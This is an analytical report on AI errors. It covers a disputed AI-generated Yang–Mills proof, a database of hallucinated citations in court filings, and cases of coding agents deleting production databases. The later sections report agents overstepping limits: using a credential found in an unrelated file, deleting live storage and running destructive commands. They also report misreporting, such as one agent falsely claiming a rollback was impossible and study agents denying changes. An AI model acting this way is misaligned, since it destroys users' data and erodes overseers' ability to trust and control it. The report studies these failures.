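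OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved existence. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross but did not release it. The model had written the proof by 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), describes their main task as checking that the formal definitions and theorem matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand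 fully.

On 25 November they released the written proof and all the other material they held. Douglas and colleagues also disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A valid theorem can be too weak to support the claim made for it. As a simpler example, suppose someone claims to have constructed eˣ and proves that their function satisfies f(0) = 1 and f(x + y) = f(x)f(y). The proof may be correct, but 2ˣ also meets both conditions. Adding the condition that the slope at zero is 1 leaves only eˣ. The committee caught a specification mismatch of this kind before it published the code.

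Whether the theorem answers the first part of the prize problem is still in dispute. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI's result proves only "weak existence", which the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Weak existence comes from a compactness argument, which shows that a sequence of approximations contains a subsequence that approaches some limit, but may reveal little about that limit. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ... has one subsequence that stays at 1 and another that stays at −1, so proving that some subsequence has a limit does not identify the limit.

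Jaffe sits on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone". Neither fact answers Woit's objection, because a major advance can fall short of the official conditions. The committee accepted a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which provides no information about the mass gap.

OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model" of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the second construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs, and calls the committee's assessments of both highly incomplete. The committee marked each item in its November release as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

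## Court records of AI errors in legal filings

Unlike a published proof, whose errors may go unnoticed until a specialist takes an interest, a legal brief has an opponent who gains from finding its mistakes. Judges sometimes describe those mistakes in their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, has collected such decisions in a public database since April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

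### What the database contains

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on false material from an AI system. The court must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An accusation from the other side is not enough, though the list includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list is not meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. For example, it omits a case if a lawyer withdraws a bad brief and the judge never writes about it.

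Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. For each case he records the court, the date, who used AI, the tool (if known), the kinds of error and the outcome. He divides errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated advice, such as relying on an overturned decision. One case can contain several kinds, as in Mata v. Avianca, for which he lists ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

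Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the database held 712 cases in December 2025, when Charlotin was finding five or six a day. It held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | — |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | — |
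| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The number of new decisions has nevertheless been falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November.

Charlotin often adds decisions long after courts issue them, which may explain some of this fall. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Adding the first quarter's 462 and about half of the second quarter's 435 gives roughly 1,630 decisions issued by 17 May. The database had only 1,455 cases on that day, so about 175 had not yet been added. If a similar number were missing on 23 November, about half of them would have to date from the third quarter to bring that quarter up to the first quarter's level. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable, since many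 of its decisions were only days or weeks old.

### Who appears in it

On 10 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) came from the United States. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported about 1,600 cases from 35 countries earlier in the year, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there, so the ranking doesn't show which country's lawyers make the most mistakes.

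Even the American count varies by source. Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases at the start of June. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal publishers, attach a warning to any decision that discusses suspected AI citations, and UNC Law Library found 889 such warnings on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). Most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 in 2026.

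In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the size of each lawyer's firm.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers practising alone | 65 of 129 firms and offices | 50% |
| Firms of 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 of 129 | 40% |
| Larger firms and government offices | 13 of 129 | 10% |
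| Cases in which the lawyer represented the plaintiff | 64 of 114 | 56% |
| Cases in which the lawyer represented the defendant | 35 of 114 | 31% |

These figures cover only lawyers whose errors courts wrote about, and don't prove that small firms make more errors. As Pfefferkorn notes, small practices dominate the American legal profession, and nobody knows how often firms of each size use AI. Large firms also make these errors. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, admitted about three dozen errors in a case in April 2026.

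Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's later count, 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. According to The Straits Times, the data suggest that specialist legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but ChatGPT could appear most often simply because more people use it.

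Some people may not know that they are relying on AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

### Why the count is not an error rate

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, tries to estimate how often AI errors occur in court cases. It divides the about 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the roughly 955 cases then in the database, and gets one documented error per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002%. Clio acknowledges that this counts only errors that someone caught. The 40 million also include an unknown number of cases in which nobody used AI.

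Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how Stanford researchers tried to estimate how many filings AI helps to write. They calibrated software that detects AI text using filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI use was fairly certain. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Surveys of lawyers also provide data on AI use, though they don't cover people who represent themselves. In Texas, the share of lawyers who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026).

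The number of documented cases depends on three quantities:

documented cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing an error × share of those errors that reach the database

The left-hand side fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The table shows how much the error rate, the second quantity on the right, would have changed under invented assumptions about the other two.

| AI-assisted filings | Share of errors that reach the database | Error rate |
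|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Fell by 19% |
| Rose by half | No change | Fell by 46% |
| No change | Halved | Rose by 63% |
| Rose by half | Halved | Rose by 9% |

The fall in cases is therefore compatible with a rising error rate. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. He may be right, but Liu and colleagues found no consistent fall in false citations across successive ChatGPT models.

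The share of errors that reach the database has probably changed since 2023, and could have risen or fallen. Lawyers and judges now know to look for invented cases, which raises the share. But judges may have stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them, particularly when someone without a lawyer makes a single mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* calls on Congress to require the federal courts' administrative office to report all AI-related sanctions and fee awards. These reports would improve the count of punished errors but would not show how many errors went unnoticed.

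Charlotin himself does not consider the problem large. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

### What a one-line entry leaves out

The database lists 2,184 cases worldwide, but Vaquill points out that not all of them led to sanctions against lawyers. Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers, and many courts only gave a warning. Of the 587 American cases that involved lawyers, Charlotin marks 116 as leading to a professional sanction.

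It is also often uncertain whether AI caused the error. In 321 of those 587 cases, the entry for the tool is "Implied". In Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions, an earlier Australian case with the same label, the court said only that the appellant had "perhaps" had help from an AI program. In Nebraska, a lawyer told the state's supreme court that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake and had not used AI. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that the justices did not believe him and referred him for discipline.

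Lawyers misquoted cases long before they used chatbots. Above the Law argues that courts rarely punished this before 2024 and that publicity about AI has made judges too quick to impose sanctions. Its example is a lawyer who cited real, relevant cases with quotations that may have been wrong but did not mislead anyone about the holdings. If judges now write about errors they once ignored, the database will grow even if lawyers make no more errors than before.

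The database also contains mistakes and judgement calls. In late January 2026 Charlotin listed what appears to be a single Maryland case twice, as *Future Field Solutions v. Nordstrand* and *Future Field Solutions, LLC v. Van Norstrand*, with the same court and date. He also included a Kansas case in which the court had not determined whether the brief contained any false material, and noted that PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, had found at least two invented items. The checker may well have been right, but the entry is based on his own product instead of a court's finding.

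Penalties can also change after the first order, so finding out what a court finally decided requires reading the orders. In an Arizona social security case, Mavy v. Commissioner, a magistrate judge imposed several sanctions on a lawyer. The court later reversed all of them but reinstated two on other grounds.

### Correcting AI errors with AI

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), the best-known case, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the dismissal of a client's injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned them, the two lawyers stood by the citations and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and stressed that they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

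Charlotin lists four such cases from 2023 that came before Mata. In the first, in April, an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer for a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake three years later with a different chatbot. The Straits Times reports that he had Claude write a motion to exclude evidence from an injury case. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

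The clerk's check found the invented quotations, and it would have prevented the problem if the lawyer had then opened the decisions himself. Instead, the repaired draft went out with less human review than the first.

In Flycatcher (2026), 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, and three rounds of AI review had missed them. Three independent reviews that each caught 80% of invented cases, a rate Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent exceeded, would together miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them. For 14 to remain, the original draft would have needed about 1,750 invented cases. The reviews must therefore have been much worse than that agent, or have missed the same cases for the same reason. Searching a legal database for the 60 names would have been a better check than another AI review of the same kind.

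Two law firms made a similar mistake with specialist tools in Lacey v. State Farm (2025). According to Charlotin, a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to write an outline for a brief, and the outline contained invented citations and quotations. Colleagues at both firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, put them into the brief, and nobody checked them. When a court-appointed official questioned two of the citations, the lawyers filed a revised brief that still contained six AI errors. The official struck the briefs, refused the lawyers' request for evidence and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

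In United States v. Farris (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court warned that the risk of AI errors remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show how the kinds of errors measured in tests of legal research tools reach a court when nobody reads the sources.

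Deleting an invented citation does not necessarily remove the error. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, lawyers removed the false cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had been cited to support, leaving the statements unsupported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up.

### Invented authority in judges' own orders

A Mississippi federal judge temporarily blocked a state law that restricts teaching about diversity in public schools. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appeals court decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, quoted invented passages of the legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. The district court explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have entered the record, but called the errors clerical.

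The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected this explanation on 22 October 2026. It vacated a preliminary injunction and sent the case to another judge, because an observer might doubt whether the proceedings were impartial.

A citation checker could have caught only one of those four kinds of error. Finding the others would have required comparing the order with the legislation and the parties' filings. A clerk who knew the case could have done this quickly, since the parties' names appear on every filing.

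An Oklahoma state judge has also admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order with two invented cases. In January 2026 Charlotin listed in the database an Indian High Court case in which the judge had cited four invented decisions.

False authority in a party's brief can also end up in a court order. *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia case in which a trial judge sided with a party that had cited cases apparently invented by AI. An appeals panel vacated the order. An error that spreads to an order is more serious than one that stays in a brief because the order binds the parties.

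Judges' errors can spread even without AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit published a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings, and cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the federal appellate rules as its authority. That rule concerns bankruptcy appeals, and the court apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on disciplining lawyers. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) found that a law firm's commentary and another judge had repeated the wrong number, and that the error was still on the court's website more than two years later. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, though an opponent might well suspect a chatbot if a lawyer made the same one today.

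### Are misstatements replacing invented cases?

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). One would expect this if more lawyers use tools that search real cases but sometimes misstate them. The available figures neither confirm nor rule out such a shift.

Demir counts 933 cases, or 42% of the 2,203 then in the database, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The two results are compatible because Demir counts cases, while the analysis counts individual errors. A brief with ten invented cases and one misrepresented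 case would count fully towards Demir's 42%, but only one of its eleven errors would be a misrepresentation.

Neither figure shows a trend. In July 2026 Blaze News gave rounded totals of 1,800 cases and 750 misrepresentations of case law. If each misrepresentation is a separate case, the share was about 42%, the same as in October. But this share changes slowly because the totals include every earlier case. Of the roughly 400 cases added between the two counts, about 45% would have involved a misrepresentation. Given the rounding, that is too close to 42% to be good evidence of a change.

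Charlotin's copy from late January contains 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January. Of these, 47 involve something invented and 16 (32%) involve a misrepresentation. This sample is too small to settle the question either, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of misrepresentations runs from about 21% to 46%, which includes the October figure.

Even better data on the trend would be hard to interpret. A judge who finds three invented cases can strike the brief without reading the real cases it cites, so the decision may not mention that the brief misstates those too. If judges read the real cases more carefully, they would record more misstatements even if lawyers made no more than before. The share of misstatements can also rise because invented cases become rarer. If courts report 80 invented cases and 40 misstatements one year, then 40 of each the next, misstatements go from a third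 of the total to half, although their number has not changed.

### Who bears the consequences

A client who did nothing wrong can lose the most. In Flycatcher, the client lost by default, without a ruling on who was right, which is an unusually severe result. Charlotin told The Straits Times that lawyers still win some cases despite false citations because they were right on the merits, and the Louisiana judge granted part of the motion even though its quotations were false.

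Among the 158 American cases in which Vaquill found a dollar figure for a lawyer, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in Couvrette. These figures combine fines with the other side's legal fees, so they measure the total cost of an error better than the severity of the punishment. Courts also suspend some lawyers from practice. In Lnu v. Blanche (2026), a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

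A lawyer's response to a questioned citation can matter as much as the original error. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, but delay, concealment and blaming others often determine how severe it becomes. In Lnu, the court said that a lighter penalty might have been appropriate if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited more of them in the next sentence.

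When a filing cites cases that don't exist, the opponent has to pay someone to search for them. Ochsner reports that a judge in Illinois ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm. Such an order moves the cost back to the people who caused it. If the court only gives a warning, the opponent bears the cost. Even if ordered to pay, a person without a lawyer may be unable to. Charlotin records a monetary sanction or an order to pay costs for only two of the 30 people representing themselves in the January sample.

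Courts lose time on searches, hearings and extra orders, and other litigants wait longer. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned in January 2026 that false opinions can also damage the reputation of the judges named as their authors. For the same reason, Castel had already ordered the lawyers in Mata to write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

To show what the lawyers had done, Castel attached to his ruling the text of one invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark against citing it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both copied the text into their databases and added links from its citations, some of which led to more invented cases. Within a few days, the publishers replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a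 lawyer for AI errors.

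## Case reports from software and engineering practice

Courts usually publish their reasons when they punish a lawyer for a false citation, but no neutral body has to investigate when an AI agent deletes a company's database. The first account often comes from the customer who lost the data. It can show that such a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often agents fail this way.

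### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Most of what outsiders know comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

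Crane gives the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of disk storage.
3. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
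4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.
5. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The backups on the same volume disappeared as well. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

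Crane had been waiting for 30 hours when he wrote his post, and many reports mistakenly give this as the length of the outage. By then his customers were working again with incomplete data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane.

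Accounts also differ on whether all the data came back. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, says that the customer has all its data again, thanks to Railway's off-site disaster backups. Crane also confirmed that Railway had restored the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap remained. This matches Crane's first post, so the article may have combined old and new information. The statements from the two companies involved are better evidence, and they indicate a full recovery.

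### Four places where the deletion could have stopped

The model made at least two mistakes. It used a credential nobody had given it for the task, and it deleted something without being asked. It could have reported the mismatch and waited for an answer.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. Neither those guardrails nor the safety rules PocketOS had written in its project settings stopped the request. A written rule can make a model less likely to produce a command, but it can't block a command the model has already produced. Crane does not say which of Cursor's approval settings were on, so it is hard to tell whether a guardrail failed or never applied. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and The Deep Dive reports that neither had made a public statement.

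Railway replied and accepted part of the blame. Its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. In a separate post about the safeguard, Abdelwahab had described delayed deletion as the default. Railway has since added the delay to the older route.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The limits he describes restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. Restricting the token to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion, but a token for managing domains on the live system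 might still have been able to delete the live volume.

PocketOS had left this token in a file that the agent could read. Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. The company also had no recent backup outside the volume, although Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Any one of these four parties could have prevented the loss, so blaming only "the AI" overlooks three of the possible remedies. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the case as an insurance loss, puts the most weight on the lack of any enforceable barrier against deletion by the agent.

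### Why the agent's "confession" explains little

Crane then asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the principles it had violated. Crane calls the reply a written confession, and it became the most quoted part of the story.

A language model writes such a reply after the event. It can report accurately what it did, because the text of the session includes its earlier commands as well as the user's question. But it has no record of the computation that led it to choose one command over another, so its explanation of why it did so is new text that fits the session and may be wrong. An accusation is also likely to produce an admission whatever the cause was, since models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user objects, as the sycophancy experiments described earlier found.

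The PocketOS reply may be unreliable. It treats the deletion as a breach of a rule against destructive "git commands", but git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which has nothing to do with git. Crane takes the reply as proof that the agent ignored its instructions, but the rules as written may not have covered deleting cloud storage. If they didn't, a clearer rule might help prevent similar deletions, but it might not help if the agent ignored its instructions.

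To distinguish between the two explanations, someone with the saved session could restart it many times from the credential mismatch, in a copy of the system where deletions do no harm. The rules would mention cloud storage in half the runs and stay unchanged in the rest. If the clearer rule made deletions much rarer, the wording was probably part of the cause. Such a test needs good records. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends keeping the prompts, the agent's plan and commands, the credentials it used, and the infrastructure and backup logs, all linked to one timeline.

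### Replit and DataTalks.Club

The Replit deletion of July 2025, mentioned in the first section, happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises the customer's account. The agent deleted the live database of an application he was building and then told him the change could not be rolled back. The platform's rollback feature restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

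The best record of a deletion by an AI agent is *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, an hour-by-hour account by Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata and blames himself for what happened. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a state file listing everything it manages.

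The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, a course platform that he also ran on AWS. He combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had left the Terraform state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build a second one. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

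While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied over an archive from his old computer containing the original state file. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. When the agent could not finish deleting the duplicates individually, it said it would run `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought the file listed only the duplicates, so this seemed sensible to him and he let the agent continue.

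The file now listed the course platform. The command removed the platform's database, network and servers, and the automatic backups disappeared too. The deleted data included two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev paid for faster support, and AWS found a copy he could not see in his own account. AWS restored the data, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

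Fortune's short summary (2026) attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop and leaves out the step that did the damage. The mistake explains why Terraform built duplicates, but the live system would have survived if the agent had not swapped the state files, or if Grigorev had checked the list before letting the command run.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

Large companies have more to lose by admitting that an AI tool caused a failure. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

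Amazon published a correction attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Last Week in AWS, a sceptical commentary on Amazon's cloud business, says the outage was in mainland China and that Kiro replaced part of the live system.

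These explanations are compatible, because tighter access controls would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and a more cautious agent might have done no harm that day even with the loose controls. Amazon is right that the same misconfiguration could cause trouble with any tool or with manual work, but that doesn't mean a human engineer would have been equally likely to delete a live environment.

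A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which failed for some customers in March 2026; more than 22,000 users reported problems. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Amazon had described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information, not because an AI system wrote faulty code. If an AI tool supplied that information, it was working as a reasoner rather than an agent.

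### What the cases share

The table compares the four deletions. "Unclear" means that the published accounts cited above do not settle the point.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Replit | Amazon Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Credentials did not match | Agent could not delete the duplicates individually | Unclear | Unclear |
| Untested assumption | The volume belonged only to the staging environment | The state file listed only duplicates | Unclear | Unclear |
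| Excessive permission | Token covered the whole account | Agent could run destructive commands | Agent could change live data during a freeze | Misconfigured access controls |
| Destructive action | Deleted the volume | Ran `terraform destroy` | Deleted the database | Deleted the environment |
| Report afterwards | "Confession" with unverifiable reasons | Accurate | False claim that a rollback was impossible | Unclear |
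| Source of the recovered data | Railway's disaster backups | Hidden copy at AWS | Platform's rollback | — |

Agents had excessive permissions in all four cases, but this partly reflects which incidents get reported, since an agent that can't delete a live system will never be reported for deleting one. The obstacle and the untested assumption are more informative. Both appear in the two cases with a detailed record, where the agent met a minor difficulty during routine work and took a much more drastic step than the task required.

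Of the agents in these cases, only Replit's clearly gave its user false information about the damage. When Grigorev asked where his database was, Claude Code told him plainly that it was gone.

Kaya and colleagues note that the instructions given to the agents at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS did not prevent the deletions, and that in each case the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach. They also tested some of these steps with six small open-weight models on invented shop data. As one hazard, they hid an administrator's credential in a table. Agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential. The PocketOS agent similarly used a token from an unrelated file, so this behaviour is not unique to that model or company.

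The agents often failed to report the harm they had done. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Restricted accounts barely reduced the loss of original records on four of the eight database systems where the researchers tried them, partly because an agent that is allowed to delete some rows can delete the wrong ones. Kaya and colleagues develop a database tool, ran several of these analyses only after seeing their first results, and did not test any of the large models involved in the real cases.

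All four real cases concern software and cloud services, where a deletion takes effect within seconds and the owner notices quickly. A wrong load in a structural calculation may cause no visible problem for years, and by then the records may not show whether an AI system produced it. The cases are therefore a poor guide to AI errors in buildings, aircraft or power stations.

### Near misses and incident databases

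*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off the prompts for approving each command. Two of their agents then deleted tables on live systems. Nobody lost anything, because both were temporary tables that the developers had recently made and planned to rebuild, and the organisation did not record a security incident. Yet the agents had enough access to delete something important. The example shows how a dangerous setup can stay out of incident records until an agent deletes something valuable, but it is anonymous and does not show how common such settings are.

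Public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news coverage. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and several databases now list the PocketOS deletion. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated incident monitor, reports "significant data loss" in its AI-written summary. The AI Incident Database does mention that Railway helped to recover the data. Anyone who adds up entries from both will count the deletion twice, and will probably overstate the damage if they rely on the OECD summary.

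Early accounts of an incident can circulate for months after they become outdated. In August 2026, the developer guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* described a practitioner's report of a nine-second deletion and said the backups could not be recovered. The details match the deletion at PocketOS, whose data Railway had restored in April.

The same guide rightly notes that such cases can inform some decisions even when nobody knows how often they occur. A company that finds a live credential within an agent's reach can remove it without knowing how often agents misuse credentials. But an insurer setting a price, or a firm deciding whether agents are worth the overall risk, needs a rate.

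As with the court records, a count of failures doesn't give a failure rate without a denominator. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, give a rough idea of how widely developers use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public work of 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. This figure leaves out AI use that left no trace. More importantly, it is a poor denominator for cases like PocketOS, because most pull requests give an agent no chance to delete a live database. The number of sessions in which an agent could reach a live system would be a better denominator.

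### A company where output doubled

The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

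The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

He and colleagues estimate that reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. Each developer therefore made more reverts, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about 22% (1.4/1.8 ≈ 0.78). If the faster work had been much worse, one might expect that share to have risen.

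Reverts also depend on people noticing a fault, and people were checking a smaller share of the work. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The table shows these changes for every 100 pull requests the company handled at the start, assuming the review figures and the volume have the same starting point.

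| | At the start | In April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a human reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 | 14 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Some errors that a reviewer would once have caught may now go unnoticed, and these would not show up in a revert rate.

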